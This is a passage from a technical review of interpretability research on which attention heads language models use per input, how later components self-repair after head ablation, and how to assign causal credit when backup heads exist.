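Part of the disagreement probably comes from what RelP leaves out. Like EAP-IG, it multiplies a difference in activation by a gradient, but it holds all attention weights fixed when computing that gradient. A head that affects the answer only by changing where later heads attend therefore scores zero. RelP also computes its gradient only on the corrupted prompt, so it estimates the effect of restoring a component in that prompt.

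EAP-IG seems to do better than RelP in a removal test. On average, removing EAP-IG's circuits reduced accuracy more than removing random components did, by an extra 56% of the model's original accuracy, compared with 11% for RelP's circuits. The random sets were meant to contain as many MLP blocks as the circuits, but the EAP-IG circuit for addition in Llama-3.2-3B includes every block, which leaves none for the random set. Some of the extra accuracy loss may therefore come from how many MLP blocks were removed rather than which ones.

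### Heads that change from token to token

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, tracked which heads were active as a model generated an answer. They hid the sentence "The magic word is", followed by a random string, in a long document and asked the model for the magic word. At each step, they counted a head as active if the token it attended to most was in the hidden sentence and matched the token the model generated.

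In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of about 13 of the 1,024 heads were active at each step, and 238 were active at one step or more. The sets of active heads at consecutive steps overlapped little, with a Jaccard index of 0.28. The active heads also differed from a fixed list of the 20 heads that retrieve most often across a dataset, with an index between 0.18 and 0.46 across five models. The index fell further with longer lists, which Lin and colleagues took as evidence that even a broader fixed list omits most of the active heads.

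The paper's own numbers support the opposite conclusion, that nearly all the active heads in Llama-3.1-8B are on the list. The Jaccard index divides the number of active heads on the list by the size of the combined set, which is at least the list's length $k$, so that number is at least $k$ times the index. With a list of 100, the index is 0.1236, so at least 12.4 of the 13 active heads are on the list. The index is low because most of the other heads on the list are idle at that step.

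| Model | Active per step | Active at some step | Index with top 20 | Active heads in top 20 | Active heads in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.0 | 238 of 1,024 | 0.35 | at least 54% | at least 95% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.7 | 149 of 672 | 0.31 | at least 64% | at least 99% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.2 | 415 of 1,152 | 0.46 | at least 45% | at least 89% |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.2 | 172 of 1,600 | 0.21 | at least 67% | at least 98% |
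| Phi-4-mini | 6.1 | 176 of 768 | 0.18 | at least 60% | at least 98% |

The model uses a handful of heads at each step. These change from token to token, but most come from the same pool of about 100. The occasional heads from outside the pool could include ones like A, which matter a great deal on a few inputs. Counting how often these heads are active can't show whether they matter, because attending to the right token doesn't prove that a head affected the output.

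### What the masking test shows

Lin and colleagues also tested whether the active heads matter. At each step they ran the model once to find the active heads, then reran the step with all of those heads masked and kept the token from the second run. Llama-3.1-8B then failed to reproduce the string in almost every condition. Masking the same number of heads, taken either from the top of the fixed list or at random, did much less damage. They conclude that the heads active at a given step are irreplaceable.

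The selection rule makes this comparison uneven. At each step, it uses the token that the model generated in the first run to select and mask exactly the heads that were attending to the answer. The fixed list was compiled without that information, so masking it removes some heads that are idle at a given step and leaves some active ones in place.

The sets were also the same size only on average. The number of active heads had a mean of 13 and a standard deviation of 7.7. At a step with 25 active heads, the first mask would remove all 25, while the fixed mask would remove about 13. One bad step can make the whole answer wrong, because an answer counts as correct only if the entire string is right. A better control would match the number of heads at every step.

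The test shows that the heads attending to the answer are important as a group for copying it, but not that any one of them is irreplaceable.

A second set of experiments does not use the generated token. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, Lin and colleagues scored each head by the share of its attention that went to the relevant passages. Masking the highest-scoring heads at each step again did more damage than masking a fixed set. Scoring heads this way still requires knowing which passages are relevant.

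Their last experiment removes that requirement as well. A small network predicted from the model's current internal state which five heads would score highest, and the attention of those heads determined which parts of the text the model could read. This was usually only slightly more accurate than using five fixed heads. Llama-3.1-8B got 45.6% of answers exactly right this way, compared with 39.8% using five fixed heads and 27.2% using five random ones. In three other models the gain over fixed heads was between 0.6 and 1.6 percentage points, and in Llama-3.2-3B the fixed heads did better by 4.4 points. With ten heads instead of five, Llama-3.1-8B's gain shrank to 0.6 points.

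### Choosing heads while the model runs

Engineers were already interested in which heads each input needs, because skipping the others makes a model faster. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Deja Vu*, tested this idea on OPT language models with 30 to 175 billion parameters. They ran each input twice. In the first run they recorded which heads and MLP neurons produced the largest outputs, and in the second they used only those. Performance stayed about the same even though they silenced up to 80% of the heads for a given token.

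Liu and colleagues distinguish this from pruning, because a head that one example doesn't need may be needed by another. To save time, they trained a small network to predict the useful heads before computing them. With this predictor, OPT-175B could skip about half of its heads without losing accuracy. When they chose the heads and neurons from each token's initial embedding alone, accuracy fell even at 50% sparsity. Which heads and neurons are useful therefore depends on the surrounding text as well as the token itself.

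However, choosing heads separately for each input may not let us remove many more than a fixed choice does. Bansal and colleagues ranked the heads in OPT-66B at the dataset level and removed about 70% of them before average accuracy dropped noticeably. The two results come from different tasks and selection rules, but together they suggest that many heads in these models are rarely needed for any input.

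Liu and colleagues also counted the heads used by at least one input in a batch. This number grew more slowly than the batch, which they took as a sign that some heads are used by many inputs. But growth would also be slower if the heads for each input were chosen at random. Ten inputs that each used a random 20% of the heads would together use about 89% of them, because the selections would overlap.

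The most recent of these methods, *PeekKV* (Go and Park, 2026), saves memory rather than time. As a model writes, each head stores information about every earlier token in the KV cache. *PeekKV* keeps more of this information for the heads that matter most to the current input. It scores each head by the largest attention weight the head gives to any one position in the prompt, excluding the very beginning and the most recent tokens. Adding up these scores over the whole response gives a reference ranking of the heads.

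They then tested how well a single token predicts this ranking. The average rank correlation was 0.58 for the last token of the prompt and 0.77 for the first token of the response. So the active heads change when the model goes from processing the prompt to generating the response. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the correlation for the first response token was only 0.41. HumanEval responses begin with about five tokens of formatting, such as the marker that opens a block of code. At the first token with real content, the correlation was 0.77 again.

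Go and Park conclude that the active heads remain fairly stable from one content token to the next. The active heads change rapidly on the hidden-string task, but that result uses a different measure. Go and Park's rank correlation covers all heads, including the many that are never very active. The hidden-string task classes each head as either active or inactive, so a head becomes inactive as soon as its strongest attention moves from the right token to its neighbour.

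The choice of token also affected how well the compressed model worked. With 10% of the KV cache, Llama-3.1-8B scored 89.9% on RULER, a test of long documents. Using the prompt instead of the first content token to choose which tokens to store lowered this only to 89.3%. Using the prompt to choose the heads as well lowered it to 78.7%. On HumanEval, with 40% of the cache, the same two changes lowered the score from 72.0% to 66.5% and then to 62.2%.

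A measurement on the right input can therefore be worse than an average if it comes from the wrong token. In ten of the twelve kinds of task that Go and Park examined, a fixed ranking prepared in advance identified the active heads better than a method that used attention in the prompt. Their own method did better than the fixed-ranking method on most tests, but on HumanEval with Mistral-7B it scored 31.1% and the fixed-ranking method scored 35.4%.

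### One circuit from two mechanisms

Inputs can also differ in how the model solves them. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tests what happens when a dataset mixes such inputs. In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B had to add numbers in half of the prompts. In the other half, it had to name the object in a given box after a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C".

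The experimenters averaged EAP-IG scores over the prompts and kept the top 5% of connections between components. They measured each circuit's faithfulness by how much of the model's logit difference remained with everything else ablated. With $m$ for the logit difference, $G$ for the full model and $\varnothing$ for the model with every component ablated, the faithfulness of circuit $C$ is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

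A score of 1 means the circuit reproduces the full logit difference, and 0 means it does no better than an empty circuit.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixed dataset worked well on both tasks, although neither single-task circuit worked on the other task. The mixed circuit was mostly a combination of the other two. Of its connections, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the boxes circuit and 2% in neither. High faithfulness therefore doesn't show that a circuit describes a single mechanism.

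An equal mixture is an easy case for averaging, because each task's components keep at least half of their average score. A mechanism that handles 5% of the inputs keeps only a twentieth, and could easily be left out of the circuit. For head A, this shrinks an effect of 2.0 logits to 0.1.

The same thing can happen within what researchers regard as one task. The experimenters made 32 variants of four tasks by changing the wording, difficulty or subject matter, then compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit worked on the other variant about as well as the other's own circuit did. In 86 pairs this held in only one direction, and in 7 it held in neither. On IOI, it held in both directions for 3 of 21 pairs. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions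 about the eighth.

The circuits' connections differed less than these results might suggest. The median Jaccard index was 0.45 for pairs that failed in both directions and 0.54 for pairs that worked in both. Two circuits can therefore share most of their connections and still fail to explain each other's inputs.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* looks for such differences without knowing the variants beforehand. It groups prompts with similar attribution scores and builds a circuit for each group. The grouping completely separated prompts from different tasks. It also separated the variants in all seven pairs that had failed in both directions, though only four of the seven then produced circuits that clearly covered different variants. For the other pairs, the groups were not consistently better than random ones, so the method finds large differences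 between inputs but can't reliably detect small ones.

### How far the results agree

The consistent and variable results differ less than they seem to. Both main studies include Llama-3.2-3B Instruct, which allows a rough comparison of its heads. On addition, the 32 heads in Li and Subramani's task circuit cover between 38% and 76% of the heads in an average prompt's circuit. On the hidden-string task, Lin and colleagues' fixed list of 20 heads covers at least 64% of the heads active at an average step, and a list of 50 covers at least 90%. By this measure, the "dynamic" heads in the hidden-string task are at least roughly as consistent as the heads used for addition.

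The unit of analysis explains more of the difference. A few dozen MLP blocks process every token, so they recur almost automatically. When Li and Subramani used MLP neurons as the units, median reuse fell from 88.6% to 3.9% with EAP-IG. The specificity gap grew from 0.7 to 29.4 percentage points, so these smaller circuits were much more specific to their tasks. Heads lie between MLP blocks and single neurons, and a single head may do different things on different inputs.

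In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this on IOI. For each head, they traced which earlier components caused it to attend to a particular token, and along which direction in the residual stream. The resulting circuits clustered by type of prompt. In GPT-2 small the clusters depended on the order of the names, while in the similarly sized Pythia-160M they depended more on the wording. The same head received different signals in different clusters, which a list of heads would not show. Similarly, when they translated the prompts, the models reused many of the same components across languages, but the signals between them were often specific to one language.

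How much the important heads vary also depends on the task. Li and Subramani's prompts follow set formats and ask for short answers, and they didn't test tasks where the model has to write at length. Lin and colleagues compare successive tokens of an answer, and the model has to find a different piece of the string for each one. We should expect more variation there, even if the model uses the same method throughout.

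The criteria for head importance measure different things, so a head can rank high on one and low on another. An attention weight shows where a head gets its information, the size of a head's output shows how much it adds to the residual stream, and a gradient score estimates its effect on the answer. Even the two gradient methods agreed only weakly on the same prompt, with an average rank correlation of 0.36. Errors in the scores would also make heads seem to vary more between inputs than they do.

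This doesn't explain all of the variation. Choosing heads from the prompt instead of the response noticeably lowered accuracy, and some circuits failed on other versions of the same task. The evidence supports using a fixed list of heads as a reasonable first guess for similar prompts at similar points in a response. There is much less support for applying that list to a new format, or for treating a head outside it as irrelevant to a particular answer.

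None of these studies reports how the exact effect of removing one head is distributed over inputs, which is needed to distinguish heads like A, B and C. An experimenter could measure this by recording the change in logit difference on each input before averaging. They could then identify a head like A, even when its average effect is only 0.1, from the share of inputs with a large change, the sign of the change and the inputs themselves.

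## Why a head can produce an answer and still be removable

Removing a head that produces an answer can have little effect, even when the effect is measured exactly on every input, because later components often restore part of what was removed. This self-repair can make a head's total effect small even when its direct effect is large. The best-known example is GPT-2 small's handling of the sentence about Mary and John.

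### The heads that choose "Mary"

Wang and colleagues explain how GPT-2 small solves the IOI task with a circuit of 26 attention heads, which they sort into seven types.

| Type of head | What it does on the example prompt |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token heads | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal a repeat |
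| Induction heads | Send the same signal, using what the previous token heads copied |
| S-inhibition heads | Carry the signal to the last token and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | Attend from the last token to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name movers | Take over from the name movers when those are missing |

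The three name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) seem to produce the answer. On average, they put 59% of their attention on the correct name, and they copy whatever name they attend to. When Wang and colleagues passed a name directly through a name mover's weights, it came out among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Wang and colleagues speculate that the two negative name movers (10.7 and 11.10) act as a hedge that limits the model's loss when it is wrong.

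They then removed all three name movers at once and were surprised that the logit difference dropped by only 5%. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Conditional Co-Ablation* and found an 11% drop, from 2.57 to 2.29. A logit difference of 2.29 still makes "Mary" about ten times as probable as "John", so removing these three heads would probably make almost no difference in a pruning study that only counted correct answers.

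Much of the missing contribution came from eight backup name movers. Their combined direct effect on the logit difference rose in steps as Gong and colleagues removed more of the name movers, from 0.57 with none removed to 1.68 with all removed. To check that this response mattered, they removed the name movers again but held the backups at their ordinary outputs. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, for a total drop of about 0.85 instead of 0.28.

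The backups' direct effect grew by 1.11, but preventing that growth caused a drop of only 0.57. This is probably because other heads change their output in response to the backups. For example, the negative name movers may suppress "Mary" more strongly when the backups promote it.

Wang and colleagues found that only four of the backups behave much like name movers. Of the others, two attend equally to both names, one attends more to the first "John", and one seems to track the subjects of clauses. The backups also contribute to the answer in the intact model, as the 0.57 shows. Removing the backups and the name movers together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

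### Cutting off a layer of heads

*The Hydra Effect* found self-repair in a much larger model, a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter member of the Chinchilla family. The experimenters used 1,209 factual prompts from the Counterfact dataset, including one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They removed the attention output of one whole layer at a time by replacing its value at the last token with values from 15 other prompts. Then they measured how far the logit of the model's top answer fell relative to the average logit.

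For most layers, the direct effect of removal was larger than the total effect on most prompts, even though the total effect also includes any disruption to later layers. The two measures correlated poorly except in the late layers. The study is named after the Hydra, the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. When the experimenters removed the attention output of layer 18, for example, the attention heads in layer 20 contributed much more than usual.

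Late MLP blocks also helped compensate when an attention layer that supported the top answer was missing. They normally lower that answer's logit, but they lowered it less without the layer.

To measure the compensation, the experimenters added up the changes in the direct effects of all later layers:

$$C(x) = \sum_{\text{later layers } l} \big( \text{Direct}_l^{\text{after}}(x) - \text{Direct}_l^{\text{before}}(x) \big)$$

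They compared this sum with the direct effect of the removed layer. In the middle layers, compensation restored about 70% of the loss, so removing a layer that contributed 2 logits would lower the final logit by only about 0.6. Compensation was incomplete on average at every layer past 13. It was most predictable at layer 23, where the size of the direct effect accounted for 92% of the variation in compensation across prompts. Almost all of the compensation there came from MLP blocks, whereas attention had a larger role earlier in the network.

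*The Hydra Effect* also uses a toy model to show why a total effect of zero is hard to interpret. Suppose a component contributes 2 logits to an answer, and removing it leaves the output unchanged. This could happen in two ways.

| | Component | Later components | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure, intact model | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Erasure, component removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup, intact model | 2 | 0 | 2 |
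| Backup, component removed | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The component has a direct effect of 2 and a total effect of 0 under both erasure and backup, and only the later components' outputs distinguish the two cases. With erasure, later components always cancel its contribution, so it never influences the answer. With backup, it supplies the whole answer in the intact model, but something else would supply that answer if the component were removed.

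### Single heads on ordinary text

Both studies used narrow sets of prompts, and *The Hydra Effect* removed whole layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed heads one at a time while models read The Pile, a large collection of general text. They used up to a million tokens per model. For each token, they compared the change in the correct next token's logit with the change in the removed head's direct effect:

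$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{Direct}$$

If a head contributes 0.5 logits and its removal lowers the correct token's logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

Most heads have a substantial direct effect on only a few tokens, so Rushing and Nanda looked at the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was highest. Many heads in the later layers showed some repair, in models of several sizes and families. The repair was usually incomplete on average, and for the same head it varied widely between tokens. Sometimes it more than made up for the lost direct effect, so removing the head made the correct token more likely. For one head in Pythia-410M, the change in the logit after removal had no clear relation to the head's direct effect, even though that effect was often large. A head's average repair rate is therefore a poor guide to the repair on any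 one prediction.

Some of the repair doesn't require any later head or MLP block to respond. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so the final normalisation divides it by a smaller number ($S'$ instead of $S$), which amplifies everything that remains. If the removed head has nothing but this normalisation after it, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{Direct}$$

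Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Scaling up the original logit by 2% adds 0.30, while losing the head's rescaled contribution subtracts 0.51. The logit falls by only 0.21 because the change in scale offsets more than half of the loss.

When Rushing and Nanda replaced the output of one head in Pythia-160M with values from random text, this scaling amplified the logits on 91% of the selected tokens. The figure rose to 99% when they used the head's mean output and to 100% when they used zero, as in pruning. Across many layers, normalisation restored around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they consider this estimate rough because the ratio is unreliable on individual tokens.

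Normalisation matters less for the outcomes that most head studies use. Multiplying every logit by the same positive number doesn't change which is highest, so normalisation can't explain why a pruned model keeps its accuracy. It also has little effect on a logit difference; scaling 3.5 by 1.02, for example, adds only 0.07.

Rushing and Nanda traced another part of the repair to individual neurons in late MLP blocks, through an effect they call anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting $0.7x$. Together they contribute $0.3x$. When the head is removed, the neuron stops subtracting, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. The remaining $0.7x$ counts as self-repair even though no other component has replaced what the head did.

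A few neurons often accounted for much of this repair. Llama-7B's last MLP block has 11,008 neurons, yet in over 40% of cases a single neuron restored at least 10% of the tested head's direct effect. Which neurons responded depended on the text. In a test on Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked in the top ten for repair on more than 16% of the tokens.

### Why a model would have backups

Backup heads seem wasteful, since nobody removes heads from a model in normal use. Wang and colleagues guessed that they came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. But the Chinchilla model in *The Hydra Effect* was trained without dropout, so its self-repair must have another cause. The paper conjectures that training itself occasionally breaks components, which would favor models that can cope with the loss.

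Rushing and Nanda favour a different explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the residual stream holds a draft of the prediction, and each layer corrects whatever error remains. Several heads may be able to copy a missing name, but the earliest one usually does so, leaving little for the others to correct. If an experimenter removes that head, the error remains and a later head corrects it.

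Some evidence from GPT-2 small fits this account. On general text, the backup name movers sometimes copy names even when no head has been removed. They also start copying names when they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. However, Rushing and Nanda observed informally that heads for some basic functions, such as attending to the previous token, don't seem to have backups, so the hypothesis may apply only to some functions.

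### Is the repair already there?

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was too noisy to have a single mechanism. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that it does have one. They propose that later components already oppose the head's signal in the intact model and stop opposing it when the signal is removed, which looks like repair.

This was tested mainly on MLP neurons rather than heads. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged whether statements were true or false. Each statement $x$ had a partner $x'$ that differed in one fact and had the opposite truth value. In each model, one or two neurons, called the core, accounted for slightly more than half of the preference for the right verdict.

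Removing a neuron gives only one data point, which can't reveal how a later component responds to smaller or larger losses. So Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of the core's signal. With $a$ for a core neuron's value on the original prompt and $a'$ for its value on the partner, they set it to

$$a(\lambda) = \frac{a + a'}{2} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,(a - a')$$

The number $\lambda$ is the dose. At $\lambda = 1$ the neuron has its ordinary value. At $\lambda = 0$ its value is halfway between its values on the two prompts, so it carries no information about which of the two the model was given. At $\lambda = -1$ it has its value from the partner prompt, as in activation patching.

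At each dose, they measured how much a later unit $r$ supported the right verdict. They did this by replacing its activation with its value on the partner prompt and recording how far the margin between the verdicts fell. Their law says that this contribution follows a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

The slope $\gamma_r$ is a fixed property of the trained model. A unit with a negative slope is a counterweight, and one with a positive slope is a relay, which passes on the core's signal.

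One neuron in Mistral-7B has an intercept of −0.39 and a slope of −0.40. It lowers the margin by 0.79 in the intact model and by 0.39 when the core carries no signal about the verdict. An experimenter with only these two values would record 0.40 logits of self-repair, although the neuron still lowers the margin, just by less.

Ahmad and colleagues found that later units' contributions changed gradually with the size of the loss, rather than staying flat until the loss was large enough and then rising. They fitted a line to each unit's contribution at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested it at one half and minus one half. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope that differed reliably from zero (52 counterweights and 16 relays). The lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variation, depending on the model.

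This doesn't show that the response is exactly linear. A quadratic curve through the same three points had about a sixth of the squared error on the new doses, and the responses levelled off beyond $\lambda = -1$. The proportion of counterweights is weak evidence about the rest of each model, because Ahmad and colleagues chose units that directly raise or lower words related to truth and falsity.

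The dose scale helps explain why repair looks so noisy. Suppose a unit's value is 5 on one prompt and 3 on its partner. Setting it to zero is a dose of −4, far past its value on the partner prompt. If the values were 1 and −1, zero would be a dose of 0. The same ablation can therefore inject a strong false signal on one prompt and none on another. Replacing the value with its mean reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In GPT-2 small, replacing name mover 9.6 with its mean gave a dose outside the range −1 to 1 on 40% of prompt pairs, compared with 8% for 9.9.

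### What the law says about backup heads

Ahmad and colleagues also tested their law on the IOI circuit, using name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Seven of the ten heads in the circuit's later layers followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Negative name mover 10.7 had the steepest slope, −0.89. This head lowers the logit of whatever token the model is currently predicting, which is called copy suppression, so it has less to suppress when the name movers are weaker. The next steepest slope, −0.13, belonged to a backup name mover.

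The response of the other negative name mover, 11.10, didn't fit a line at first, because 11.10 was responding to 10.7 as well as to the name movers. When Ahmad and colleagues held 10.7 fixed along with the core, the response became nearly linear.

These results explain copy suppression well, but "release of opposition" is a misleading description of the backups. In Gong and colleagues' test, the backups already contributed 0.57 logits toward "Mary" in the intact model, and they contributed more when the name movers were removed. A line with a positive intercept and a negative slope can describe this change. But researchers call a head a backup when it contributes more to the answer after another head is removed, and these heads do that. The law describes how gradually the response grows, and it doesn't show that backups are an illusion.

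Ahmad and colleagues also acknowledge that their results don't rule out units that barely respond in the intact model and become active only after an ablation. They found that normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the repair they checked. This is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's figure of around 30%, because replacing a neuron's value with its value on another prompt doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream the way deleting a head does.

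### How repair changes with model size

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, separate self-repair into parts instead of looking for one law. They removed heads that retrieve the correct name on IOI prompts and split the result as

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

The deficit $D$ is the direct contribution lost by removing the heads, and the harm $H$ is how far the logit difference fell. The other three terms offset the deficit. Copy-suppression heads subtract less ($R$), the remaining heads and MLP blocks change their contributions ($B$), and normalisation rescales the result ($N$). In GPT-2 XL, removing the ten strongest retrieval heads triggered 0.97 logits of repair, including 0.32 from weaker copy suppression and 0.51 from the remaining heads and MLP blocks.

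This formula attributes the repair to individual components, so it doesn't show whether each component responds linearly. Another of their experiments suggests that copy-suppression heads and backup heads respond to different things. In the Pythia models, the researchers hid the retrieval heads' output from selected later heads, while the rest of the model still received it. The copy-suppression heads subtracted less, as they do when the retrieval heads are actually removed, but the backup heads hardly changed. The backup heads therefore seem to respond to wider changes in the model rather than to the missing output alone.

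Gupta and colleagues then compared six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. Removing the same number of heads would do different amounts of direct damage in each model, so they measured recovery from a fixed direct deficit of 0.5 logits. Pythia-410M recovered to 0.05 logits above its original logit difference, while Pythia-12B remained about 0.38 logits below its own.

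The table shows where the repair came from in a second comparison, which used 2,000 new prompts and deficits of about 0.8 logits. All values are in logits. A negative number in a middle column means that the corresponding part of the response made the damage worse, while negative harm means that the logit difference rose.

| Pythia model | Deficit | Released suppression | Other heads | MLP blocks | Normalisation | Harm |
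|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.09 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The three smaller models compensated fully for the damage. In Pythia-410M, most of the compensation came from released suppression, while in the 1B and 1.4B models almost all of it came from other heads. In the three larger models, 54% to 68% of the deficit reached the output.

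Part of the difference comes from how much suppression there is to release. Copy-suppression heads subtract about 1.1 logits in the intact 410M model but only 0.2 in the 12B model. Gupta and colleagues suggest that smaller models tend to favour the correct name too strongly in their middle layers and correct this later. They did find that the logit difference peaked before the last layer in the four smaller models. But the peak disappeared when they compared the correct name with the average of all other tokens instead of with the wrong name, so this explanation is tentative.

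The larger models still have active backups. In the 12B model, other heads restored a net 0.07 logits, yet holding the main backup heads at their ordinary outputs increased the harm by 0.30. Some heads may reduce the damage while others increase it, but Gupta and colleagues haven't tested this. The backup response also involves more heads in larger models. One head provided at least 90% of the positive response in the 1B model, while it took 34 in the 12B model.

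Size can't be the only factor, because the Chinchilla model restored about 70% of the loss in its middle layers, while Pythia-6.9B, which is about the same size, restored only about a third. The two studies removed different components and used different tasks. The table also includes only one trained model for each Pythia size, so some of the differences in it could be quirks of individual training runs.

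### From "removable" to "unused"

A pruning study measures only the harm $H$. If $H$ is close to zero, the removed head may have contributed nothing, or it may have contributed a lot and later components made up for the loss, as happens when the name movers are removed. A head can therefore be removable even if the model uses it.

Self-repair is less of a problem when the only goal is a smaller model, because the pruned model will also repair itself, as long as further pruning doesn't remove the backup heads.

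Results from a small model may not carry over to a larger one. Pythia-410M could lose retrieval heads that contribute half a logit with no harm, but most of the same loss would reach the output of Pythia-12B. Gupta and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they stored the retrieval heads' weights at 4-bit precision, a common way to compress models. The share of the resulting deficit that reached the output rose from 55% in Pythia-410M to 91% in Pythia-12B. In the OPT family, it rose from 41% at 125 million parameters to 98% at 6.7 billion.

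They also pruned half of the heads in each Pythia model, always sparing the copy-suppression heads. When the pruned half included many of the strongest retrieval heads, larger models repaired less of the damage. When the pruned heads were chosen at random, average repair was close to zero and showed no steady trend with model size.

Larger models do not necessarily have fewer removable heads. Bansal and colleagues' pruning of OPT-66B suggests that a large model may have many heads that do little for a given task. But the Pythia results suggest that a larger model is less likely to make up for the loss when pruning removes a head that the task depends on.

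## How to assign causal credit when heads have backups

Testing a head on a single prompt avoids the distortions of averaging, but it doesn't reveal what the head did if other heads compensate for its removal on that prompt. The name movers in GPT-2 small supply most of its preference for "Mary", yet removing them barely changes that preference. Philosophers have debated this kind of case for decades, using examples of rocks thrown at bottles, and interpretability researchers have recently begun using their solutions.

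### The counterfactual test

We often decide whether one event caused another by asking whether the second would have happened without the first. The philosopher David Lewis built a theory of causation on this idea in 1973, and Mueller argues that interpretability research takes it for granted. Applied to an ablation that changes nothing, the reasoning is:

1. A head helped cause an answer only if the answer would have been different without that head.
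2. Removing the head shows what the model would have answered without it.
3. Removing the head leaves the answer the same.
4. So the head did not help cause the answer.

The second premise is fairly safe, given a sensible replacement value. The first premise is the weak one.

Mueller explains why with a standard example in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. In overdetermination, both rocks hit at the same moment, and the bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown. By the first premise, neither throw caused it to break. In preemption, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives. The bottle would still have broken without Suzy's throw, so her throw fails the test even though her rock broke the bottle. *De Facto Dependence*, which uses a window instead of a bottle, points out that the two throws seem to have the same counterfactual status.

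Lewis tried to allow for such cases by counting a chain of dependences as causation. Suzy still gets no credit, because the last link in her chain is missing. If her rock hadn't hit the bottle, Billy's would have. Counting chains can also give credit to something that didn't cause the outcome. Mueller uses the example of a hiker who sees a boulder rolling down a mountain, ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder and the survival depended on the ducking, but the boulder didn't save the hiker's life. In a model, one head may strongly affect a second head that strongly affects the answer, and still have almost no effect on the answer itself. Problems with preemption led Lewis to later revise the theory quite radically, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*.

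Hall's *Two Concepts of Causation* argues that "cause" can mean either dependence, which the counterfactual test measures, or production, in which one event helps bring another about. Suzy's throw produced the breaking, even though the breaking didn't depend on it. Similarly, the name movers helped produce "Mary" without "Mary" depending on them.

Backup heads are an example of preemption. In 2024, Mueller knew of no confirmed case of overdetermination in a large language model, because the contributions of several components usually add up, so removing any one of them has a visible effect. But the choice of outcome can create overdetermination. Suppose two heads each add 2 to a logit difference and everything else subtracts 1, for a total of 3. Removing either head lowers the difference to 1. If the experimenter records only whether the answer is right, removing either head alone changes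 nothing, but removing both makes the answer wrong.

### One prompt and two heads

Suppose that on one prompt a primary head $P$ contributes 2.0 logits to the difference between "Mary" and "John". A backup head $B$ in a later layer contributes nothing while the primary is there and 1.8 once it is gone. With $v$ for what the two contribute together, depending on which of them are on,

$$v(\varnothing) = 0, \quad v(\{P\}) = 2.0, \quad v(\{B\}) = 1.8, \quad v(\{P,B\}) = 2.0$$

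These four values are enough to work out every measure in the table.

| Measurement | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the primary | 0.2 | How much worse is the model without the primary? |
| Remove the backup | 0 | How much worse is the model without the backup? |
| Remove both | 2.0 | How much does the answer depend on the pair? |
| Remove the primary, hold the backup at 0 | 2.0 | How much did the primary supply in the ordinary run? |
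| Remove the backup once the primary is gone | 1.8 | How much would the backup supply if the primary failed? |
| Shapley values | 1.1 and 0.9 | How much does each head add on average, if they join in random order? |

All of these numbers come from one prompt, so averaging over inputs can't explain why they differ. If the goal is a smaller model, the relevant number is the 0.2 effect of removing the primary head, as long as the backup stays. If the goal is to stop the model from giving this answer, the relevant number is the 2.0 effect of removing both heads, because removing only one will fail. The 2.0 effect of removing the primary with the backup held at 0 is the most useful result for explaining why the model chose "Mary".

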